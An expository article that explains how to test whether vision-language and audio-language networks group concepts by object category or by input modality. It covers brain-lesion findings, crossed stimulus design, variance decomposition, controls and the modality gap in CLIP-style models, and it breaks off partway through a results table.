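# How to tell whether a trained neural network organises concepts by object category or by input modality

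## What organisation by category or by modality means

An artificial neural network that handles both pictures and words turns each input into a list of numbers, and we can measure the distance between any two lists. The inputs might include a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a hammer and the written word "dog". One network might place the photograph of the dog closer to the photograph of the hammer, because both are photographs. This network groups concepts by input modality, the channel (image, text or audio) through which they reach it. Another might place the photograph of the dog closer to the word, because both are about dogs. This network appears to group concepts by category, the class of object they belong to, such as animals or tools.

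A photograph of a dog may lie closer to the word "dog" than to a photograph of a hammer even if the network doesn't group concepts by category, because the photograph and the word both represent a dog. A network could link every photograph to the right name without grouping animals together. A fairer comparison uses the word "horse" instead of "dog". If the photograph of the dog lies closer to "horse" than to the photograph of the hammer, category has affected these distances more than modality has.

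### Networks, layers and embeddings

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on one number. Each layer works on the output of the layer before. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. An input's embedding at a given layer is the list of numbers that represents it there. A list of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so there is a distance between any two inputs, which can change from layer to layer. Most current networks are transformers, which split the input into tokens (pieces of words, patches of a picture, short stretches of sound) and keep a separate list for each token. Researchers often average these lists to get a single embedding for the whole picture or recording.

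Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, differ mainly in where the two modalities first meet. CLIP is a dual encoder, with separate encoders for images and text. Their outputs meet only in a joint output space, where training moves each image closer to its caption. LLaVA-1.5 attaches a vision encoder to a language model, so images and text meet at the language model's first layer.

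Models that also take sound mostly extend the attached-encoder design. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder and an audio encoder, each with about 600 million parameters, that feed a much larger language model. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) presents a single model for text, images, audio and video. Some designers have begun to merge the encoders. *OmniEncoder* (2026) replaces the usual pair with one transformer, and in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) images and sounds each pass through a small separate input stage before a shared transformer processes both. Fuyu and Gemma 4 have no dedicated encoder at all and feed lightly processed image patches straight into the language model.

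Separate encoders create some separation by modality before any training. The two encoders share no weights, and both start with random weights. The photographs of the dog and the hammer pass through the same arbitrary function, while the word "dog" passes through a different one, and nothing yet places the word near its photograph. Pictures and words can therefore land in different regions for reasons unrelated to learning. A shared transformer reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because patches and words still enter by different routes. Separation between photographs and words in a trained network therefore means little until one compares it with the separation in an untrained network of the same design.

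The choice of layer also matters. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) used 31 concepts that exist both as pictures and as sounds (a cow, a siren, a door knock), with 40 images and 40 recordings of each. At every layer they trained a decoder, a simple classifier that predicts a label from embeddings, to identify the concept. Guessing would score about 3%. For images in Gemma 4 12B, the decoder's accuracy rose from 8.4% at the entrance to the transformer to 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, whose language model receives the output of a vision encoder, accuracy was already 94.2% at the entrance. Comparing the two models at the first layer therefore means comparing nearly raw input in Gemma with images that have already been recognised in Qwen3-VL. For sounds in Gemma, accuracy rose from 5.2% at the entrance to 87.7% at layer 6, then fell to 36.1% by the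 last layer.

Categories may line up across modalities only in a network's later layers, or not at all, so a claim about how the network organises concepts should specify the layer. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that in CLIP, a decoder can recognise objects in photographs at earlier layers than written words, and that a decoder trained on one kind of input succeeds on the other only in the deepest layers. The words in that experiment were pictures of text, so strictly they were a second kind of image.

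### The patients and the two hypotheses

Neuropsychologists debated a closely related question about the brain long before such networks existed. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, described four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. All four had trouble identifying living things and foods but did far better with inanimate objects.

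Two of them, J.B.R. and S.B.Y., spoke fluently enough for detailed testing. In the central experiment each man saw 96 coloured pictures, half of animals and plants and half of inanimate objects, and named or described each one. He then heard the 96 names and tried to define them. Three judges decided whether the core of the concept had come across, and gave no credit for the broad class alone ("plant" for a daffodil). These are the percentages correct:

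| Patient | Living things, pictures | Living things, spoken names | Inanimate objects, pictures | Inanimate objects, spoken names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6 | 8 | 90 | 79 |
| S.B.Y. | 0 | 0 | 75 | 52 |

The patient J.B.R. could define a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but to "parrot" he answered "don't know". To control for animals being harder or less familiar, Warrington and Shallice matched the animals and inanimate objects for word frequency. In a further test they used drawings with published familiarity ratings, and S.B.Y. still identified 13% of the animals against 60% of the inanimate objects. An earlier patient, V.E.R., had the reverse pattern, which general difficulty cannot explain.

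The table crosses category with input modality, and category has a much larger effect. Warrington and Shallice also inferred that two stores of meaning were damaged, one visual and one verbal, so the founding paper of the field proposed organisation by both category and modality. Later accounts of the paper tend to leave out the second proposal. To test it, they checked whether a patient failed on the same items each time, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (no relation) to 0.71 (perfect agreement). J.B.R. scored 0.61 over two sessions with the same 40 drawings, but only 0.26 between the drawings and their spoken names, which was not statistically significant. S.B.Y. was also consistent within each modality, but between modalities he was consistent in only one of two sessions. A patient could therefore know an object from its picture and reliably not know it from its name. The evidence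 for separate stores is weaker than the evidence for the category effect, since it comes from two patients and, as Warrington and Shallice admitted, holds strictly only for inanimate objects.

Warrington and Shallice suggested that the category effect might come from a difference between sensory and functional information. People tell a lion, a tiger and a leopard apart by their plain, striped or spotted coats, but tell a jar, a jug and a vase apart by what they are for, because each can vary widely in appearance. If the brain stores sensory and functional information in separate systems, damage to the sensory system will impair knowledge of living things most, even without a separate store for animals. J.B.R.'s scores on 26 narrower categories, with 12 words in each, supported this sensory/functional theory. He defined only one precious stone and two kinds of cloth, which are inanimate but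 which people tell apart largely by look and feel. His scores for musical instruments (2 of 12) and body parts (10 of 12) didn't fit the living/non-living division, and Warrington and Shallice left both as anomalies.

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, rejected this approach as reductionist. On their domain-specific account (a "domain" is a broad category), evolution has produced distinct neural systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, and damage to one of these systems causes a genuine category deficit.

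Each side has findings that are hard to explain, and Gainotti (2015) sets out the main ones in *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper*. If the sensory/functional theory is right, patients who have lost knowledge of living things should also have lost more visual than functional knowledge, but only some have. Whether living things depend more on visual properties depended on how researchers counted those properties. Farah and McClelland had volunteers mark visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions, counted as functional only what a thing does or is for, and found a large difference between living things and artefacts. Caramazza and Shelton compared sensory descriptions with all non-sensory ones and found no significant difference.

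The domain-specific account predicts a clean division by category, but several research teams have confirmed that musical instruments tend to group with living things and body parts with artefacts. Defenders of the account attribute this to poorly matched familiarity and word frequency, but at least one study controlled for both and still found that instruments grouped with living things. Gainotti leans towards a sensory-motor successor to the older theory but concludes that the evidence cannot settle the matter.

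Another possibility is that concepts have no separate stores by category or modality. Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, summarise a "unitary" account in which every concept is a pattern over one shared set of properties, and damage affects categories unequally because their properties co-occur in different ways. All these accounts are attempts to explain the same patients, so the deficits that follow damage to a network may not reveal how it organises concepts. Farah and McClelland, for example, produced a deficit for living things in a small artificial network with no division by category by damaging units that represented visual properties.

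### Input modality and property type

Much of the older debate uses "modality" to mean property type, the kind of information a concept contains, rather than the channel of input. *The Role of Body-Related and Environmental Sources of Knowledge* (Gainotti, 2012) uses the word this way when it reviews how much different "modalities", such as how a thing looks, how it sounds and what the hand does with it, contribute to a concept. "Striped" is a visual property whether it comes from a photograph of a tiger or from the sentence "tigers have stripes", even though the photograph and the sentence differ in input modality.

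The question about networks concerns input modality, as the contrast between pictures and spoken names did, rather than property type, as the sensory/functional contrast did. The category hypothesis is that a network groups its representations by what a thing is, regardless of input modality, and the modality hypothesis is that it groups them by input modality, regardless of what the thing is. The modality hypothesis is much closer to the 1984 proposal of separate visual and verbal stores than to the sensory/functional theory, though that theory is what most people remember from the paper.

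Property type still matters for networks, because its effects can be mistaken for those of category. If a network's embeddings of animals and tools form two clear clusters, the split might reflect category, but it might equally arise because animal concepts consist largely of perceptual properties and tool concepts largely of facts about use. Testing only ordinary animals and tools cannot distinguish these explanations. Violins, elbows and rubies are more useful test items, because their main properties are not the type usual for their category.

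Those properties need to be chosen carefully. In the surveys of healthy people that Gainotti reviews, volunteers rated vision as the main source of knowledge for every category, including artefacts. The next most important sources were hearing, smell and taste for living things, and action and touch for artefacts. A test that equates "animal" with "visual" would therefore be based on a false assumption.

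### Three senses of "organised"

Two researchers can disagree about whether a network is organised by category or by modality, and both be right. A hypothetical layer with only two units shows how.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 10 | 3 |
| Photograph of a hammer | 10 | 0 |
| Word "dog" | 0 | 3 |
| Word "hammer" | 0 | 0 |

In one sense, a layer is organised by whichever factor accounts for most of the spread among its embeddings. Here the two photographs lie 3 apart, and the photograph of the dog lies 10 from the word "dog". Over all six pairs, modality contributes 400 of the 436 units of squared distance, or 92%, so the layer is organised by modality in this sense. The modality hypothesis predicts the same result for real networks, and the separation of images from text in CLIP's joint space, known as the modality gap, seems to support this prediction.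 The category hypothesis predicts that a photograph of a dog will lie closer to the word "horse" than to a photograph of a hammer.

Organisation can also refer to what single units, or single directions in the embedding space (often called features), respond to. Unit 1's response depends only on modality and unit 2's only on category, so the layer is split evenly. Under the category hypothesis, many units should behave like unit 2 and respond to dogs, for example, in any modality. Under the modality hypothesis, units should respond to inputs of one modality only. Real units can also respond to a combination of the two, such as photographs of animals but not photographs of tools or words for animals. Such a unit fits neither hypothesis in its pure form.

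The remaining sense concerns computation, meaning which factor the network's behaviour depends on. Suppose the next layer classifies things as living or non-living using only unit 2. Silencing unit 1 removes 92% of the squared distance but changes no answers, while silencing unit 2 preserves nearly all the distance but makes the layer unable to do the task. In this sense, the category hypothesis predicts that removing some set of units would stop the network recognising animals from photographs, words and recordings alike, but leave its recognition of tools intact. J.B.R.'s scores looked like that. The modality hypothesis predicts that removing some set of units would stop the network recognising anything from images but leave its recognition from words intact.

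Ogata and Nakashima ran an intervention of this sort on Gemma 4 12B. They gave it pictures, asked "Is this alive?", and added heavy random noise to the image tokens after one layer at a time. Noise at any layer up to about the 23rd reduced accuracy to what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. Noise at later layers did not reduce accuracy. By then the language model had already extracted the information it used from the image tokens, so the answer no longer depended on them, even though a decoder might still find categories there. This is a good reason not to treat a decoder's success as evidence about computation.

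The two hypotheses conflict directly only in the distance sense, because a larger share of the distance for one factor leaves less for the other. In the other two senses, both can hold in the same network, and even the balance of distances can differ between layers. Research on the brain has also moved towards accepting both. Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in *Concepts and categories*, conclude that category and sensory modality jointly constrain how the brain organises knowledge.

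Networks that produce both text and images show signs of a similar mixture, although these experiments concern the modality of the output. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tested whether adding a direction to a model's internal activations shifts both the text and the images it produces. The direction for formality worked in both, while the direction for camera height changed images but affected text only when the model had to choose between set answers. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found a sharper split after teaching two models made-up names for visual concepts. Both models could draw new combinations of the concepts on request, but neither could describe the concepts accurately in words, and some descriptions were no better than guesses. The size of the gap depended on the type of concept.

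## Designing a stimulus set that separates category from modality

Because one layer can group its inputs by category and by modality at once, an experiment has to vary the two independently. A crossed design does this by presenting every category equally often in every modality. The smallest version has four groups of stimuli: photographs of animals, photographs of tools, names of animals and names of tools. Recordings of animals and of tools would add two more groups.

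Brain researchers have already built sets like this. *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories* (2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers named 25 animals and 25 tools, shown as pictures or written words, while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The researchers matched the animal and tool names for length, frequency, concreteness and number of meaningful parts. They also asked 50 people online to name the pictures, to check that each picture and its word stood for the same concept.

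### Why one modality is not enough

A picture-only set can show whether a network separates animals from tools in pictures, and a text-only set can do the same for words. A text-only set was enough for Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), who tested in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* whether training on images changes how language models arrange concepts such as cat, feline and animal. They compared seven language models with the vision-language models built on top of them and found almost no change. The similarities between concepts in each language model correlated at 0.95 or more with those in its vision-language counterpart. Both also agreed about equally well with WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into a hierarchy (correlations of 0.38 to 0.43). Because these comparisons involve no images, they don't show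 where the models would place a photograph of a cat among these concepts.

Testing pictures and words separately in the same network doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a layer has three units and gives these embeddings:

| Input | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Photograph of a hammer | (3, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |
| Word "dog" | (−3, 1, 0) | (−3, 0, 1) |
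| Word "hammer" | (−3, −1, 0) | (−3, 0, −1) |

In both cases the average of all four embeddings is (0, 0, 0). Each embedding has a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from that average, so the total squared distance to explain is 40.

Replacing each embedding with the average for its modality gives the share due to modality. These averages are (3, 0, 0) for photographs and (−3, 0, 0) for words, each with a squared length of 9, so the total over the four embeddings is 4 × 9 = 36. Replacing each embedding with the average for its category gives the share due to category. In Case A the category averages are (0, 1, 0) for the dog and (0, −1, 0) for the hammer. In Case B they are (0, ½, ½) and (0, −½, −½), with a squared length of only ½. The remainder is the interaction, a category difference that takes a different form in each modality. For the photograph of the dog in Case B, it is (3, 1, 0) − (3,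 0, 0) − (0, ½, ½) = (0, ½, −½).

| Source of variance | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | 4 × 9 = 36 (90%) | 4 × 9 = 36 (90%) |
| Category | 4 × 1 = 4 (10%) | 4 × ½ = 2 (5%) |
| Interaction | 0 (0%) | 4 × ½ = 2 (5%) |

In Case A the second unit separates the dog from the hammer in both modalities. In Case B the second unit separates them in photographs and the third unit separates them in words, so the two distinctions are unrelated. A researcher who tested only photographs or only words couldn't tell the cases apart, because the photographs produce the same activations in both cases and the words lie 2 apart in both. The difference appears only in the distances between photographs and words. In Case A the photograph of the dog lies 6.0 from "dog" and 6.3 from "hammer", while in Case B it lies 6.2 from both.

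In Case B, category gets 5% even though the photographs and words share no direction for category, because averaging them leaves a little of each. The test for a shared direction is how far the category share exceeds the interaction share. Let *p* be the arrow from the average photograph to the photograph of the dog, and *t* the matching arrow for words. The category sum is |*p* + *t*|² and the interaction sum is |*p* − *t*|², so category exceeds interaction by 4*p*·*t*. The difference is positive only if the two arrows point partly the same way. It is 4 in Case A and 0 in Case B. If the arrows pointed in opposite directions, category would get 0% and interaction 10%.

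Statisticians call this method analysis of variance, and researchers have applied similar methods to language models. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits embeddings into a part that depends on a token's position and a part that depends on its context. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits them by three variables of a task, with a term for every interaction. The shares of variance sum to the total only if the design is balanced. If most of the photographs showed animals and most of the words named tools, category and modality would overlap, and the analysis couldn't separate their effects.

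The 90% share for modality is invented, but a large share is realistic for a dual encoder. In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), images lie closer to other images, and texts to other texts, than images do to texts.

### Concepts, captions and sounds

With only one animal and one tool, even Case A is poor evidence for the category hypothesis, because a network that just matched each photograph to its name would produce the same numbers.

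Using more concepts fixes this, because a random split of *N* concepts into two equal groups accounts for, on average, 1/(*N* − 1) of the variance between them. That is 100% with two concepts, 14% with eight, and about 2% with 50. With a set as large as the one in the brain experiment, chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce a sizeable category effect.

The stimulus set also needs several photographs of each concept, because a single photograph of a dog might be unusually dark or show mostly background. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) averaged the embeddings of all the photographs of each of 1,854 concepts from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. Averaging removes the differences between individual dogs, so category and modality account for a larger share of the remaining variation. Shares from averaged embeddings are therefore not comparable with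 shares from single photographs.

Writing text that matches a photograph is harder than it seems. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) measures how similar a model's embeddings are for images and their captions, but notes that an image and its caption are not exactly equivalent in meaning. At each layer, it subtracts the average similarity of mismatched pairs, leaving only the similarity specific to matching pairs.

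Settings cause a worse problem. If the dogs and horses stand on grass, the hammers and saws lie on workbenches, and the captions mention these settings, then the setting separates the categories in both modalities. This difference will show up as an effect of category rather than an interaction between category and modality, so crossing the two in the design doesn't prevent the error. Varied or plain backgrounds help, as does using the same sentence frame for every concept, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a hammer".

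Oneata and colleagues placed each word in ten sentences written by GPT-4o and averaged the results. This suits their goal of getting good embeddings of word meaning, but in a test of category, sentences written separately for each word could reveal the category through verbs like "barked".

The photographs should contain no legible writing. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a test with pictures of colour words written in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue. In 87 of 90 pictures, CLIP's image embedding was closer to the colour the word named than to the ink colour. A brand name on a hammer could therefore introduce text into the image half of the design.

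Audio stimuli can be either spoken names or natural sounds. A spoken name is still language, as it was for Warrington and Shallice's patients, whereas a bark is a sound the dog itself makes. Natural sounds limit the choice of concepts because many things make no distinctive noise. Ogata and Nakashima got their 31 concepts by matching the 1,000 image classes in one collection with the 50 sound classes in another. Tools also make noise mainly when someone uses them, so a recording of a hammer includes the sound of wood and nails.

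### Layers, tokens and held-out concepts

The variance split subtracts embeddings from one another coordinate by coordinate, so they must all come from the same space. In CLIP, only the joint output space qualifies, because coordinates inside the separate image and text encoders don't correspond to each other. In models that feed several encoders into one language model, every layer of the language model qualifies, and *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) makes its comparisons there.

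A photograph may occupy hundreds of tokens and a word only one or two, so the researcher has to decide which tokens to average. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses only the recording's tokens for audio and the description's tokens for text. This keeps the wording of the surrounding question out of both embeddings.

Silence can also distort the average. According to *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), the speech model LLaMA-Omni always receives 300 audio positions, covering 30 seconds, however short the recording. A one-second bark fills about ten of them. Averaging all 300 would give an embedding that mostly reflects padding, so the paper analyses only the positions that contain audio.

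Which of a word's tokens to use depends on the model. Oneata and colleagues got much better results from the language model Gemma when they used only the word's last token. Gemma processes text from left to right, so if a word like "screwdriver" is split into several tokens, only the last one reflects the whole word. For DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, they averaged all the word's tokens. They also got their best text embeddings by averaging several layers, but a study of where in the network categories form can't do this, because that would mix the layers it compares.

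The experiment should test each decoder on concepts that were absent from its training. If a decoder is trained on some photographs of dogs and succeeds on others, it may have learned to recognise dogs rather than animals. With 25 animals and 25 tools, a researcher could train it on 20 of each and test it on the remaining ten, then repeat until every concept has been tested. Oneata and colleagues did this for properties such as "is dangerous", using ten different splits for each.

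### Objects that look like animals

Most animals have eyes, a mouth and limbs, and few tools do. A network that grouped pictures only by visible shape would therefore seem to group them by category. Adding written words to the stimulus set helps somewhat, because the word "dog" doesn't look like a dog. But CLIP's text encoder learned by matching text to photographs, so its embedding of "dog" may contain information about what dogs look like.

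Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, separated appearance from category with nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an object and a version of the object shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. They gave the 27 pictures to VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 specific classes but not trained on animacy. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much the last layer's responses differed. They then correlated these differences with two ideal patterns, one that groups the cow mug with the mug (animacy) and one that groups it with the cow (appearance). The two patterns are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so a network could match one without matching the other.

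Both networks matched the animacy pattern and showed no trace of the appearance pattern. People who arranged the pictures by similarity also favoured animacy (0.66), but appearance clearly affected them too (0.41). In the region of the volunteers' visual cortex that represents objects, however, the response to the cow mug was more like the response to the cow than to the ordinary mug. Chen, Leys and colleagues (*The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, 2023) used electrical recordings to show that this resemblance arises early, before the brain's response reflects what the object really is.

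Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, enlarged the set to 99 pictures and tried to find out what would make a network behave like the visual cortex. Most of their tests used AlexNet, an early image classifier. These are the correlations with each pattern, including those from the first study:

| Network and training | Animacy pattern | Appearance pattern |
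|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (27 pictures) | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet (27 pictures) | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| AlexNet, standard training | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on pictures with misleading textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on more natural categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, with feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, retrained to separate animals from objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, retrained to count lookalikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
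| CLIP's image encoder | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Texture could plausibly explain why the network grouped lookalikes with objects, since a cow mug is as smooth and shiny as any other mug and standard AlexNet relies on texture more than shape. Training on misleading textures cut its texture-based decisions from 57% to about 23%, but it still grouped the lookalikes with objects. Only explicit training on lookalikes reversed the result, and retraining the last two layers was enough, so the grouping depends heavily on the training objective.

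For image classifiers, then, looking like an animal doesn't explain the separation between animals and objects in the last layer. Whether the separation reflects animacy is less certain. These networks were trained to label coffee mugs, among other classes, so they may simply have recognised the cow mug as a mug. Raw image similarity may also have contributed. Bracci and colleagues found that the pixels of each lookalike resembled those of its matching object more than those of other objects, and that there was no such resemblance to its matching animal.

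CLIP is more relevant here because it handles both images and text, and it placed the lookalikes midway between animals and objects. So when a network like CLIP separates photographs of animals from those of tools, appearance may account for part of the separation. Duyck and colleagues tested CLIP as a case of learning from language, but it also differs from AlexNet in its design and training data, so language may not explain this placement.

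Lookalikes, such as a cow-shaped mug, would be a useful addition to a crossed set, but they are hard to name. The word "mug" omits the resemblance, while "cow-shaped mug" puts an animal's name in an object's caption. Appearance is also only one of the features that distinguish animals. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. Including plants, which are alive but don't move about, and cars, which move but aren't alive, would help to separate some of these.

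### Controls

The same stimuli should go through several untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights. These copies provide a baseline for category as well as modality, because some units in untrained networks already respond more to one category than another.

Shuffling the category labels shows how large an effect chance alone can produce. Bracci and colleagues did this 10,000 times. In a crossed set, the shuffle should move whole concepts, so that the photographs, name and recordings of a dog all get the same new label. This preserves the links between photographs and their names, and a real category effect has to exceed whatever those links produce by themselves. The test also needs enough concepts. There are only three ways to divide four concepts into two pairs, so the true division would score highest by chance a third of the time.

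Pictures of animals and tools should match in brightness, contrast, colour, size in the frame and amount of fine detail. Running the whole analysis on raw pixels will reveal differences that the matching missed. Ogata and Nakashima removed all but the coarsest detail from their images and measured how much this changed the arrangement of embeddings in Gemma 4 12B, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.52 at layer 1 and 0.27 at layer 48, so a difference in fine detail between animals and tools could affect any layer but would distort the earliest layers most.

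Names should match in word frequency, ideally as counted in the network's own training data, and in the number of tokens the network splits them into. They should also match in concreteness. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) measures how much each word contributes when CLIP matches a text to an image. Concrete words contributed more than abstract ones, even when they were rare, and many common but abstract words contributed little. If the text is presented as a picture of a word, the effect of spelling should also be checked. *Reading Between the Layers* compares each photograph's similarity to the right word with its similarity to a decoy chosen for its spelling.

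### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have crossed animals and tools with input modality in one trained network and divided the variance between category and modality. Ogata and Nakashima's set of images and recordings comes closest, because they also sorted its concepts into animate and inanimate for their "Is this alive?" test. Someone could run the variance split on this set, but its inanimate group includes sirens and door knocks rather than a clear category such as tools. Their decoders also identify individual concepts, and are tested on new images and recordings of concepts they have already learned.

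The decoders in *Reading Between the Layers* have to work across photographs and pictures of words, but they predict the specific object, so they could succeed just by linking each photograph to its name.

*AV-JEPA* (2026) plots embeddings of 11,143 video clips from 60 classes, grouped into six broad families that include animals, instruments and vehicles. The clips form clear clusters by family, and the paper concludes that meaning rather than modality structures the space. The design can't rule out modality, because each clip gets a single embedding for its picture and sound together. Modality never varies without separate embeddings for, say, the sight of a dog and the sound of one.

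## Measuring distances between representations

After running a crossed set of stimuli through a network, a researcher can compare the distances between their embeddings. Most published work on distances in vision-language models concerns the modality gap, which is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. The gap contains no information about category, so for that the researcher needs the distances between individual stimuli.

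### The modality gap

The usual formula is

gap = |x̄ − ȳ|

where x̄ is the average of all the image embeddings and ȳ is the average of all the text embeddings. Researchers normally scale every embedding to length 1 first, so the gap can range from 0 to 2. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, measured a gap of 0.47 in a CLIP-style model on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Some papers report the square of this distance instead, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing figures.

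The gap depends only on the two averages, so it can be much smaller than the distance between a photograph and its own caption. In the MSCOCO experiment the gap was 0.47, while the distance between a photograph and its caption averaged 1.15 and hardly varied. The gap therefore accounts for only a sixth of the squared distance between matching pairs, and most of what separates a photograph from its caption differs from one pair to the next. Grassucci and colleagues take the nearly constant distance as evidence that roughly the same vector separates every photograph from its caption, but in that case the gap would also be about 1.15.

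Another measure is linear separability. A researcher trains a decoder to tell image embeddings from text embeddings, and its accuracy ranges from 50% when the two are thoroughly mixed to 100% when a flat boundary separates them. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO and found a gap of 0.88 and a separability of 99.98%. A modified training method reduced the gap to 0.12, but the decoder still identified the modality 74% of the time. Even a small gap is easy to detect if the embeddings vary little in its direction.

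A gap of 0.5 is large if photographs typically lie 0.1 from one another, and small if they lie 1.0 apart. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a relative measure, which compares the distance between matching pairs with the spread of the embeddings. In Case A of the previous section, the photograph of the dog lies 6 from the word "dog" but only 2 from the photograph of the hammer, so the gap is large in relative terms too.

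### Why the gap exists

Liang and colleagues (2022) first described the modality gap in *Mind the gap* and found that it exists before training. Mager and colleagues summarise the finding as each encoder's random weights mapping all its inputs into a separate narrow cone. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, using 50 random initialisations of CLIP and 5,000 images and texts. The distance between the modalities was much larger than the spread within either. A gap alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to organise concepts by modality.

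Comparing a trained network with untrained copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can create a gap even when there is no difference in modality. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on pictures of handwritten digits. For each digit, the encoders received two differently rotated, cropped and noisy copies, and training rewarded them for matching the copies. There was no gap at the start, but by the end the encoders' average outputs were 0.75 apart, and a decoder could identify with perfect accuracy which encoder had produced each output.

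The explanation lies in the contrastive loss, the quantity that CLIP's training minimises. For each image, the model measures the similarity *s* to every caption in a batch and converts these similarities into a probability that the right caption is the match:

P = exp(*s* of the right caption / τ) ÷ sum of exp(*s* / τ) over all captions

Training pushes P towards 1. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect P. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the only other caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches during training, P is already 99.995%. Moving the image closer to its caption would barely improve the training objective, although 0.3 is far below the maximum similarity of 1. At a temperature of 1, P is only 52%, so training still pushes strongly to separate the right caption from the wrong one. In the digit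 experiment, the gap was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. Chowers and colleagues attribute it to the separation between the two clouds of embeddings at initialisation. In their analysis, training first flattens each cloud in the direction of the gap, after which the loss no longer moves the clouds along that direction. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an information imbalance, since a caption mentions only part of what a photograph shows. Chowers and colleagues reply with a proof that when two images share one caption, the loss is lowest if all three embeddings coincide. However, the proof concerns the best possible solution, and they acknowledge that real training tends to stop before reaching it. The digit experiment is stronger evidence against both explanations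 as general rules, because it produced a gap without initial separation or information imbalance. But it used a very small network, and either factor could still enlarge the gap in CLIP.

### What closing the gap does to categories

If the modality gap hides an organisation by category, closing it should make the categories easier to detect. Grassucci and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the loss, one that pulls matching pairs together and one that spreads different pairs apart. They then clustered the embeddings and used the V-measure (0 to 100) to score how well the clusters matched the true classes. They also measured retrieval, the percentage of texts whose nearest image or video was the correct match.

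| Dataset | Gap, standard → new loss | V-measure | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs and class names) | 0.86 → 0.09 | 67.0 → 67.9 | 82.0 → 82.4 |
| MSCOCO (photographs and captions) | 0.47 → 0.03 | 13.0 → 23.6 | 74.6 → 70.3 |
| AV-MNIST (digits as images, speech and text) | 0.20 → 0.09 | 77.6 → 82.7 | 87.1 → 88.7 |
| MSR-VTT (video, sound and captions) | 0.29 → 0.07 | 23.3 → 32.1 | 34.2 → 32.8 |

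Clustering improved on every dataset, but not in proportion to the change in the gap. The gap shrank most on CIFAR-10, where clustering barely improved. On MSCOCO, fixing the temperature alone closed three quarters of the gap, reducing it to 0.12, but left the V-measure unchanged at 13.0. The new loss changes more than the gap, and those other changes may explain part of the improvement in clustering.

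In a cleaner test that involved no retraining, Grassucci and colleagues shifted a standard model's embeddings of MSR-VTT until the gap between modalities was zero. This raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and barely affected retrieval. Retrieval depends only on which image is nearest to a text, and a shift that adds about the same amount to every cross-modal distance leaves the ranking unchanged. Clustering depends on all the distances, including those within a modality. In the standard model's embeddings of MSCOCO, a text's nearest neighbours were all texts.

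Mager and colleagues compared several ways of closing the gap between image and text representations in CLIP. Their own method replaces some of the wrong captions in the loss with images, so that the model also has to tell images apart. They trained decoders to detect 80 kinds of object in each modality and scored the decoders by mean average precision (0 to 100). They also tested the models on ImageNet, where a model picks the nearest of 1,000 class names for each photograph.

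| Training method | Gap | Object decoding, images | Object decoding, text | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 51.9 |
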